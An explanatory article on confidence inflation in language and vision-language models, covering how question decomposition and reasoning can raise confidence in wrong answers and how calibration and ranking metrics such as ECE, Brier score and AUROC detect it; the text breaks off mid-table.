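# Confidence inflation in language and vision-language models: why splitting a question into parts can raise confidence in wrong answers

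## What is a model's confidence, and what changes when a question is split into parts?

Confidence inflation is a rise in a language model's confidence score without a matching rise in accuracy. Language models are programs that produce text, and vision-language models also take in images or video. Both can do better on a hard question if they first write and answer a few smaller questions. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* that adding these questions and answers often raised the scores of wrong answers too, which they called confidence inflation. People use such scores to decide which answers to accept and which to hand to a human, so a wrong answer with a high score is accepted without review.

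Suppose we give a vision-language model a photograph of a man at a curb and ask "What is the man waiting for?", with four options: (A) a bus, (B) a taxi, (C) a friend's car, (D) a train. It answers B, with a score of 0.45. It then writes two smaller questions about the photograph, "Where is the man standing?" and "Does he have luggage?", and answers that he is outside an airport terminal and has a suitcase. With these lines added to its input, the model answers the original question again. It still chooses B, but the score is now 0.80. The right answer is A, because there is a bus stop sign above the man's head. Both of the smaller answers were true, but neither had anything to do with the sign.

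Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, show a similar real case in which the model reasons freely step by step instead of answering smaller questions. It answers "3 inches" when the correct answer is 2, and its confidence in that answer rises as it reasons, until it exceeds the confidence the model had without reasoning.

### From tokens to a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses the question, any image and the text it has written so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

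These probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a piece of text. If "taxi" has a probability of 0.9, random sampling would produce "taxi" nine times out of ten at that spot. Reading that number as confidence that the man is waiting for a taxi assumes that the probability of the word matches the chance that the answer is correct. This is sometimes a reasonable assumption. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models' probabilities roughly matched how often their answers were correct on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters.

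We call this kind of confidence answer-token probability. An answer usually has several tokens, so we need a way to combine their probabilities into one number. The table shows the results of three common methods for an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, and for an answer of one token with probability 0.60.

| Score | Formula for n tokens | Three tokens | One token |
|---|---|---|---|
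| Lowest token | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product over tokens | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Inverse perplexity | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The product is the probability of that exact answer. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, call it the simplest measure, but it shrinks with every added token, so long answers score low just because they are long. Inverse perplexity corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this can mask one low-probability token among high ones, as the 0.80 shows. Jang and colleagues instead used the lowest token probability, assuming that the least certain token may be where the answer fails.

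When an answer is a single token, there is nothing to multiply or average, so all three scores are equal. This is normally the case for a bare letter such as "B", since each lettered option corresponds to one token, as Kadavath and colleagues point out. The results of Welch and colleagues fit this. When the model answered directly on MMMU-Pro-Vision, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions shown as images, the product and perplexity performed identically to three decimal places. They performed differently on OK-VQA, where the model answers in its own words.

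Even on a multiple-choice test, answers can be longer than one token. Jang and colleagues instructed their models to reply with the option's letter, but they report 13 generated tokens per direct answer on MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge. Their three scores also led to different accuracies there. Some answers must have continued well past the letter, and in those the lowest probability may belong to the phrasing rather than to the choice between A and B.

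When answers are free-form, a model also splits its probability between different wordings of the same correct answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". It can therefore give each wording a low probability even when nearly all of its probability is on answers that name Washington.

### Asking the model, and asking it repeatedly

The self-check probability, which its inventors call P(True), puts a finished answer back in front of the model. For the man at the curb the prompt might run:

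> Question: What is the man waiting for? Proposed answer: a taxi. Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false?

The score is the probability of the token for "true". Welch and colleagues instead require the model to reply yes or no and compute the score as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), which ignores the probability of other tokens. If "yes" gets 0.60 and "no" gets 0.20, the score is 0.75. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also adds up the probabilities of spelling variants of "True" and of "False", such as those with a leading space or capital letters, because a model's vocabulary can contain several variants of each word.

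The self-check involves asking the model a question, but the score still comes from a token probability. The score depends a good deal on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that it tended to be near 50% for typical answers when the prompt had no worked examples. They also note that a model generally has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied, so the name "self-check" is slightly misleading.

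Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *ConfTuner* (2025) has the model finish its answer with a phrase like "Confidence: 80%". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, ask for a number from 0, no belief in the answer, to 10, full confidence. Words work too: *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for anything up to 0.1 to "Almost certain" for 0.9 and above. For the man at the curb, a prompt could be:

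> What is the man waiting for? Give the letter of your answer, then your confidence that it is correct, from 0 to 100.

The model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its output. It might write "80" when that token had a probability of 0.3, and neither figure has to match the probability of the token "B". Stated confidence is attractive mostly for practical reasons, since anyone can ask a model for it, whereas most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) observes.

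Agreement needs no token probabilities either. The user runs the same question K times with random drawing switched on and counts how many runs give the most common answer:

agreement = (runs that give the most common answer) / K

If a model answers "taxi" in seven of ten runs, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to improve answers rather than to measure confidence. They sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and took a majority vote, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The size of the majority can also serve as a measure of confidence. This measure requires several runs instead of one and a way to decide when two answers are the same, which is easy for single-letter answers but hard for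 paragraphs.

### Computed and stated confidence come apart

A model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in 30 models on eight classification tasks. The question-by-question correlation averaged 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was low partly because models trained to follow instructions tended to score near the top on both measures, which left little variation to correlate. Still, a user who sees "9 out of 10" learns little about the underlying probabilities.

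The gap can also be large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a similar difference for images. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, had to identify dishes in about 100 food photographs, both clean and artificially degraded. Its stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition, regardless of accuracy. The mean probability of its answer tokens was more informative. Under strong glare, with 87% of answers right, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. The gap was larger on clean photographs, but accuracy there was 99%, so that result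 rests on about one mistake. In severe darkness, accuracy fell to 22% and neither measure changed much, so the title overstates what the model knew in that case.

Comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached different conclusions, and shows that the result can depend on how confidence is measured, even for the same answers. There is some evidence that the two track different things. In the experiments of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. A result about one kind of confidence therefore needs to be tested separately for the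 other.

The field's terms can obscure the difference between computed and stated confidence. Jang and colleagues use "self-assessed" confidence throughout to mean the lowest answer-token probability, and they never ask the model how sure it is. For GPT-4o, the one closed model in their study, they switched on an option that returns token probabilities. Smith and Ferrie use "self-assessment" both for token scores and for asking the model about its answer. Welch and colleagues use "self-reported confidence" for the yes/no self-check, which they also read from probabilities. Confidence inflation was first reported for computed confidence, and whether stated confidence rises in the same way has to be tested separately.

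### Splitting the question

*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, BG and colleagues, 2023) defines question decomposition, the procedure in the airport example, as breaking a complex main question into simpler, logically related sub-questions, answering those, and using the results to help answer the main question. In the paper's example, a person who meets an unfamiliar wild animal finds it hard to answer "Does this animal pose a threat to me?" directly, but can more easily answer "Does the animal have sharp canine teeth?" and use that answer to help judge the threat.

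Splitting a question into parts takes several calls to the model. The model first answers the main question directly, which gives the base answer. In response to a second prompt, it writes sub-questions, and it then answers each of them. The last prompt contains the main question again, along with the sub-questions and sub-answers, and the model's response is the refined answer. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so only the input text differs between the base answer and the refined answer. Every token probability depends on that text, so the confidence score can change whether or not the added text contains any evidence.

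Free step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, also puts text between question and answer, but the model writes it in one go and without a set format. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares chain of thought with two forms of decomposition. In one, the model writes sub-questions and sub-answers in a single pass, with the main question in view. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate context without the main question. Jang and colleagues' method is close to the factored form, since each sub-answer comes from the sub-question plus any image or video. However, their final prompt also includes the model's earlier answer.

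The format affects how much the final answer depends on the text before it. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the intermediate text, the final answer changed in 9.6% of cases with free reasoning, 28.7% with single-pass decomposition and 33.6% with factored decomposition. They consider this greater sensitivity a strength because it means the written steps affect the answer, but it also means a bad sub-answer is more likely to change the final answer.

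What makes a decomposition good? Khan and colleagues judge it by its effect. Write a for the true answer, v for the image and q for the question. A decomposition is good if

P(a | v, q) < P(a | v, q, sub-questions and sub-answers)

that is, if reading it raises the probability of the true answer. The definition is silent about wrong answers. Go back to the curb and suppose that "bus", the true answer, had a probability of 0.10 at first and 0.15 afterwards, while "taxi" went from 0.45 to 0.80 and the other two options lost the difference. By the inequality this is a good decomposition. It is also a textbook case of a wrong answer gaining confidence.

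In their experiments, Khan and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a decomposition as good only if the model then gives the true answer. They measure how many wrong answers decomposition corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. When the smaller of their two BLIP-2 vision-language models wrote its own sub-questions for A-OKVQA, a set of image questions that need outside knowledge, it corrected 7.8% of its wrong answers and made 10.9% of its right ones wrong. About half of its original answers were wrong, so it gained about four correct answers per hundred questions and lost about five. An answer that is wrong both before and after decomposition adds to neither count, even if its score rises from 0.45 to 0.80.

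## How can one tell that confidence has risen too far?

A confidence score of 0.80 is too high if fewer than 80% of the answers that receive it are right. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, testing this requires many answers, each with a score and a judgment of whether it is right. Jang and colleagues reported that mean confidence rose by 0.11 with sub-questions while accuracy hardly changed, but an average does not show which answers gained confidence.

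Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly and gets 60 right. Its confidence is 0.80 on every right answer and 0.55 on every wrong one, so its mean confidence is 0.70. The model then answers again with sub-questions and sub-answers in its input, and gets the same 60 right. In case A, its confidence rises to 0.85 on the right answers and 0.75 on the wrong ones. In case B, it rises to 0.98 on the right answers but only to 0.555 on the wrong ones. The mean confidence is 0.81 in both cases.

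Both cases count as confidence inflation because accuracy stayed at 60%, but their consequences differ. A user might accept every answer scoring at least 0.70 and check the rest by hand. Before the change, this user would have checked all 40 wrong answers. The user would still check them all in case B, but would accept them all in case A.

### Measures of calibration

The most direct measure is mean confidence minus accuracy. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For n answers:

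gap = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. In the example, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.21 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

Averages can also mislead because overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and got 79% of answers right. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and, with one exception, underconfident on science trivia. On the hardest version of a task about predicting people's lifespans, they stated an average confidence of 34% when the true chance was 9.6%.

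Expected calibration error, or ECE, deals with some of this cancelling by sorting answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Within each bin it takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, then averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

With ten bins, the ECE of the direct answers in the example is 0.60 × |1 − 0.80| + 0.40 × |0 − 0.55| = 0.34. It is high because every answer in the upper bin is right and every answer in the lower bin is wrong, so calibrated scores would have been 1 and 0 instead of 0.80 and 0.55. The ECE rises to 0.39 in case A and falls to 0.23 in case B.

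However, the result depends on the bins. With three equal bins, both of case A's scores fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.60. The ECE is then 0.21, so case A looks better than both the direct answers and case B. Few people would use three bins, and real scores are more spread out, but within any bin, right answers with scores that are too low can still offset wrong answers with scores that are too high.

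Stated confidence makes the problem worse because models reuse a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each of six models used its three most common numbers for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Most bins are then nearly empty, and the ECE depends on two or three of them. Michael and colleagues put answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1.0 in a separate bin, so that claims of certainty would not mix with scores in the nineties.

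Confidence scores can also have a perfect ECE and still be useless for finding wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. A model that gave a confidence of 0.60 for all 100 answers in the example would have an ECE of 0, but its user could not tell from the scores which 40 to check.

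The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The direct answers score 0.60 × 0.20² + 0.40 × 0.55² = 0.145. The score worsens to 0.239 in case A and improves to 0.123 in case B. Because the errors are squared, raising confidence in a wrong answer from 0.55 to 0.75 worsens the score far more than raising confidence in a right answer from 0.80 to 0.85 improves it.

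| | Direct | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 60 right answers | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Confidence in the 40 wrong answers | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.555 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| ECE, three bins | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.239 | 0.123 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this score as a baseline for the stated confidence of 15 models, and five did worse.

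The drawback of the Brier score is that it combines calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones in a single number. The model that always gives a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate them at all. Its Brier score is 0.240, almost the same as in case A, where the separation is perfect but the calibration is bad. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to the Brier score for this reason in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a paper on systems that may decline to answer.

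It also matters which scores go into the formula. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) includes the model's probability for all four options of each question, not just the one it chose. That is a reasonable way to test a model's probabilities in general, but the simple gap would not show inflation. If the four probabilities add up to 1, their mean is always 0.25, and exactly a quarter of the options are right, so the gap is zero however confident the model becomes in its choice.

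Jang and colleagues also defend their score with a correlation. They sorted base answers by confidence, divided them into ten bins, and found an average correlation of 0.95 between confidence and accuracy across the bins. More confident base answers therefore tended to be right more often. But a correlation doesn't measure whether confidence is too high overall. If confidence were 0.20 above accuracy in every bin, the correlation would still be 1. They also calculated it only for base answers, whereas the inflation they reported is in refined ones.

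### Measures of ranking

If confidence scores are used only to pick the least certain answers to send to a human, they need to rank wrong answers below right ones, but they don't need to be calibrated. A common measure of this ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

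Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks, does the same for correctness (all right answers tie, and so do all wrong ones), and computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

ρ = covariance(confidence ranks, correctness ranks) / (product of their standard deviations)

Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1, but it can't reach 1 when many distinct confidence scores are compared with right-or-wrong verdicts, and its maximum depends on accuracy. For a large set of answers with no tied scores and an accuracy of a, the correlation is roughly (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3a(1 − a)). A perfect ranking gives 0.87 when half the answers are right and only 0.52 when 90% are. If reasoning makes a model much more accurate, its Spearman correlation can fall even though the ranking is as good as before.

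The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, follows what happens as a user discards answers, starting with the least confident. With a perfect ranking, accuracy in the example climbs from 60% to 100% by the time 40 answers are gone. With a random ranking it stays near 60%. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines PRR from the areas under these curves:

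PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Two papers, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) and *ReDAct* (2026), stop the curve once half the answers have been rejected, the first because rejecting more is rarely practical. PRR values from papers with different cut-offs are not comparable. Stopping halfway also means PRR doesn't depend on the order of answers within the more confident half, where wrong answers with inflated confidence tend to end up.

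Without a cut-off, the opposite problem arises, and a few confident mistakes get too much weight. Traub and colleagues show this for curves based on the error rate among accepted answers. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong, the error rate is 100% when the user accepts one answer and at least 50% when the user accepts two. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, such mistakes made the worse of two methods look like the better one, and many of the images involved had ambiguous or incorrect labels.

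Their alternative divides by all the answers, including rejected ones. The generalized risk at a threshold τ is

generalized risk = (number of wrong answers with confidence of at least τ) / n

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, averages this risk over every coverage level, where coverage is the share of answers the user accepts. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 0.5. Traub and colleagues also derive it from AUROC and accuracy, a:

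AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The second term depends only on how many answers are wrong, so it remains even when the ranking is perfect. AUGRC therefore suits a user who cares about undetected mistakes, whatever their cause, but it can improve while the ranking gets worse. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 70% while AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.65. AUGRC improves from 0.128 to 0.119, although the scores have become much worse at picking out mistakes. Welch and colleagues report benchmarks where AUGRC improved while PRR and Spearman correlation fell.

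In the 100-answer example, none of these measures changes. Every right answer scores above every wrong one, both before the change and after it in cases A and B, so AUROC, Spearman correlation and PRR are all 1 and AUGRC is 0.08. (Spearman correlation can reach 1 here because there are only two distinct scores.) The user with the threshold of 0.70 accepts 40 wrong answers in case A, but a study that measured only ranking would not detect this problem. If the wrong answers' scores had risen to 0.86, just above those of the right answers, AUROC would have dropped from 1 to 0.

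### A uniform rise and a loss of ranking

Suppose a calibrated model gives 50 answers a score of 0.80, of which 40 are right, and another 50 a score of 0.40, of which 20 are right. If every score rises by 0.11, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy goes from 0 to 0.11, as does the ECE, and the Brier score worsens from 0.200 to 0.212. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the ranking of the answers hasn't changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point about AUROC in general terms.

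How much harm a uniform rise does depends on the starting point. Adding d to every score changes the Brier score by

d² + 2 × d × gap

where the gap is the one before the rise. If the scores were too high or about right, this is positive and the Brier score gets worse. It improves only if the scores were too low by more than d/2 on average. A uniform rise is also easy to undo, since subtracting d from every score restores the original numbers.

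If confidence gets worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in a fixed set, it must have risen more for at least some wrong answers than for right answers that used to rank above them. But an uneven rise does not always worsen the ranking. In case A, confidence rose four times as much for the wrong answers as for the right ones, yet the ranking did not get worse because the initial gap between them was large enough.

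Scores can also lose their order when they crowd near 1. Suppose a right answer scores 0.93 and a wrong one 0.90. If both rise, they may end up around 0.999, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The right answer may still rank higher, but if the difference is only 0.0003, rounding can turn it into a tie and a slight change in the model's wording can reverse it. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found that scores clustered closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, more so for wrong answers than for right ones.

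### A comparison that shows which answers gained

One can test whether wrong answers gained confidence by having the same model answer the same questions with and without the intermediate text. Fu and colleagues did this with seven models on MMLU, using one prompt that asked for just the letter of the answer and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. They compared the two confidence scores for each question with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance would explain. Because both prompts used the same questions, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the result.

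They also averaged confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and found a larger rise among the wrong ones. Separate averages are more informative than one overall mean, but they can still mislead, because the wrong answers in the two conditions come from different sets of questions. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers, 20 with a confidence of 0.45 and 20 with 0.65, for a mean of 0.55. Reasoning corrects the first 20 and leaves the other answers and their confidence unchanged. The mean for wrong answers rises to 0.65 only because the lower scores are no longer included.

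Splitting the questions by what happened to each answer avoids this:

| Direct answer → answer with added text | Same answer? | Effect of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | Yes, on multiple-choice tests | The user is more likely to accept a right answer |
| Wrong → right | No | The user is more likely to accept the correction |
| Right → wrong | No | The new mistake is harder to catch |
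| Wrong → wrong | Sometimes | The mistake is harder to catch |

In the example, every answer is either right both times or wrong both times. Grouping the answers this way shows confidence gains of 0.05 and 0.20 in case A, and 0.18 and 0.005 in case B. Welch and colleagues used all four groups and reported the share of answers in each whose confidence rose or fell. These shares show the direction of the change but not its size, so a rise of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.40.

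There is one more thing to separate. When the added text changes the model's answer, the two scores belong to different answers. Return to the man at the curb, and suppose the model first gave "taxi" 0.45 and "train" 0.20. After reading its sub-answers it switches to "train", with a score of 0.80. The reported confidence has risen by 0.35, from 0.45 to 0.80. The confidence in "train" has risen by 0.60. For a base answer a, a refined answer b and added text t, the relation is

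score(b with t) − score(a) = [score(b with t) − score(b)] + [score(b) − score(a)]

The first bracket is the text's effect on the model's confidence in one fixed answer. The second is the difference in confidence between two answers without the text, which is −0.25 here. A study that reports only the total can therefore understate how much the text raised the model's confidence in its new answer.

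As a check, Fu and colleagues held the answer fixed by keeping only the questions where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Over all questions, GPT-4o's ECE improved from 0.13 to 0.11 with reasoning, but on questions where its choice stayed the same, it worsened from 0.07 to 0.09. Across all seven models, ECE rose on this subset. The subset is not a fair sample, though, because it leaves out every question where reasoning changed the model's answer.

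Re-scoring keeps questions in the comparison even when the added text changes the model's answer. The researcher puts a chosen answer after the question, with and without the added text, and records the probability of the answer's tokens each time. Welch and colleagues used a version of this method, keeping the answer fixed and altering the reasoning before it. Accuracy then cannot change, so any change in ranking comes from the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The self-check probability averaged 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

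Confidence and squared error exist for each answer, so the researchers tested differences in these pair by pair. ECE exists only for a whole set of answers, so they drew 1,000 random resamples of the questions, keeping the pairs together, to see how much the difference in ECE varied.

Finally, the refined answer should not be selected for its confidence score. If a model produces four refined answers and the software keeps the one with the highest confidence, the mean confidence of the kept answers will usually rise even if the added text doesn't change confidence on average.

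## What did the study that named confidence inflation measure?

Jang and colleagues selected their refined answers by confidence score. On average, these answers were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the base answers, yet their mean confidence was 0.11 higher. Selecting by score can by itself raise mean confidence like this, so it matters how they obtained the scores.

The researchers mainly wanted models to answer more questions correctly without further training. They noticed the rise in confidence because it made their software choose wrong answers. The paper went online in September 2025 and appeared that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

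### From one question to four candidate answers

The study's method, Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning (C2R), begins with the base answer. If that answer's score reaches a threshold, the software returns it and stops. Otherwise, the model writes five sub-questions and answers each in one sentence at most. The software then forms four pairs of sub-questions and puts each pair, with its sub-answers, into a separate prompt with the main question. The model answers each prompt, and the candidate answer with the highest score becomes the refined answer. A second threshold determines whether the refined answer replaces the base answer.

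A full run takes eleven calls to the model: one for the base answer, one for the sub-questions, five for the sub-answers and four for the candidates. The model always picks the most likely token, so the candidates differ only because their prompts contain different pairs. Five sub-questions can form ten pairs, and Jang and colleagues do not explain how the software picks four of them, beyond requiring that the four pairs be different and that each contain two different sub-questions. Two different pairs drawn at random share a sub-question two times out of three, so the four prompts tend to overlap substantially.

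### Results with unchecked sub-questions

The study tested four small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2-VL-2B) and one large closed model, GPT-4o. All five can process images as well as text. The small models answered questions from five benchmarks, but GPT-4o answered only those from MMLU, MMMU and EgoSchema because of the cost.

For Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, Jang and colleagues also tried two simpler procedures. In one, the model writes a single sub-question and uses its sub-answer without checking it. In the other, the model uses all five sub-answers in one prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

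| Benchmark | Material | Qwen: direct | One | All five | LLaVA: direct | One | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version with ten options | 38.6 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated steps | 62.6 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| MMMU | College exam questions with images | 50.2 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
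| EgoSchema | First-person videos of daily activities | 68.0 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 43.0 | 40.2 | 39.8 |

A single sub-question raised accuracy in five of the ten comparisons and lowered it in four. Using all five sub-questions raised it in seven and lowered it in three. Qwen gained about four points on MMLU-Pro either way but lost 2.6 on MMMU. Jang and colleagues write that one sub-question improved LLaVA-OneVision on the text benchmarks, but in their own figures its accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.9 points. Adding sub-questions did not reliably improve accuracy. The full C2R procedure, with its two thresholds, matched or beat direct answering in all 23 comparisons.

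These are all accuracy results. Jang and colleagues do not report mean confidence for either simpler procedure, although the software can compute it without extra model calls.

### The mascot question

One of the study's failed examples is the StrategyQA question "Would Bobby Jindal's high school mascot eat kibble?" Jindal attended Baton Rouge Magnet High School, whose mascot is a bulldog, and kibble is dog food, so the expected answer is yes. The model's base answer was also yes.

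The model then wrote five sub-questions: who Bobby Jindal is, what a high school mascot is, what kibble is, what a mascot's diet is, and how mascots typically eat. None of them is about which school Jindal attended or what its mascot was. The answer about Jindal covers his political career but not his school, which is unsurprising because the model had to answer without seeing the main question. The last two answers contradict each other, since in one, mascots are not living organisms and do not consume food, and in the other, they eat like regular students.

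Jang and colleagues consider only the definition of kibble directly useful, and it appears in just four of the ten possible pairs of sub-answers. Most of the refined candidates were wrong. The example shows how true but unhelpful sub-answers, together with a few odd ones, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Jang and colleagues give no confidence scores for the example, so it doesn't show confidence inflation.

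### Which answers gained the 0.11?

Jang and colleagues write that sub-questions often raise confidence "even for incorrect answer candidates", but they give no separate figure for wrong answers. Confidence in wrong answers could therefore have barely changed despite the reported average, as in case B of the 100-answer example.

Mean confidence minus accuracy grew by about 0.113, but calibration did not necessarily get worse. The lowest-token score is meant to be conservative, and if the base scores were 0.11 too low, the refined scores would be about right.

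The correlation of 0.95 between confidence and accuracy across ten bins doesn't settle this, since it doesn't depend on the overall level of either. It also makes the link look stronger than it is for individual answers, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation between them. Suppose accuracy rises evenly from 40% in the lowest bin to 94% in the highest, and every answer's confidence score equals the accuracy of its bin. The correlation is then 1 across the bins but only 0.37 across individual answers.

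Other tests suggest that at least one of the five models was badly calibrated even without sub-questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B answering MMLU questions directly, with an accuracy of 58%. They used a different prompt and scored answer options rather than whole replies, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but it is too large to ignore.

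It's also unclear which questions the averages cover, because Jang and colleagues don't specify this in the text or in the caption of the chart that compares confidence. The plots next to that chart show threshold settings for Qwen2.5-VL on MMLU, MMMU and EgoSchema. Based on the table above, Qwen's accuracy on those three benchmarks is on average 0.33 points lower with one unchecked sub-question than when it answers directly. The difference is also 0.33 points with all five sub-questions, and both differences round to the reported 0.3.

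This could be a coincidence. But if the chart does come from one of these simpler runs, each question had only one refined answer rather than the most confident of four, and the objection about selection would not apply to the 0.11. However, the paper defines a refined answer as the most confident candidate, which suggests that the chart does involve selection.

The first threshold could introduce a different kind of selection. On MMLU, about 68% of base answers score high enough for C2R to skip the sub-questions. If the averages cover only the remaining questions, they exclude the highest base scores, so the average base score is lower than it would be across all questions.

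Suppose every question has a typical confidence score of 0.70, and the wording of a prompt moves it to 0.60 or 0.80 with equal chance. With a threshold of 0.70, only questions whose base answers scored 0.60 go on to the sub-questions. When a new prompt again gives these questions 0.60 or 0.80 with equal chance, their mean confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.70, even though the new prompt is no more favourable than the old one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Running the sub-questions on every question would avoid it.

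Reply length may also matter. Some direct replies continued past the option's letter, and a longer reply has more chances to contain an unlikely token. If the longer prompt made the model reply with just "B" instead of repeating the option's text, the lowest-token score could rise even if the probability of "B" stayed the same. Jang and colleagues do not report the length of refined replies separately.

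### The effect of picking the highest score

Keeping only the most confident of four candidates raises mean confidence even if the candidates' scores just vary around the base score. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of about 0.107 between the candidates for a question would be enough to produce a rise of 0.11. This calculation illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size in the study. Real scores cannot exceed 1, so they have little room to vary when a model is nearly certain, and overlapping prompts make the candidates more alike.

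Jang and colleagues' worked examples show how much the spread can differ between questions. For simplicity, each example uses one sub-question per prompt and five candidates. The first question asks which particle turns lithium-6 into lithium-7. The model's base answer was an alpha particle, but three of the five candidates gave the right answer, a neutron. The second question asks for a summary of how someone cleans objects in a video. The base answer was right, but all five candidates were wrong.

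| Question | Base score | Candidate scores | Mean candidate | Highest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium reaction | 0.54 (wrong) | 0.48, 0.53, 0.50, 0.97, 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.97 (right) |
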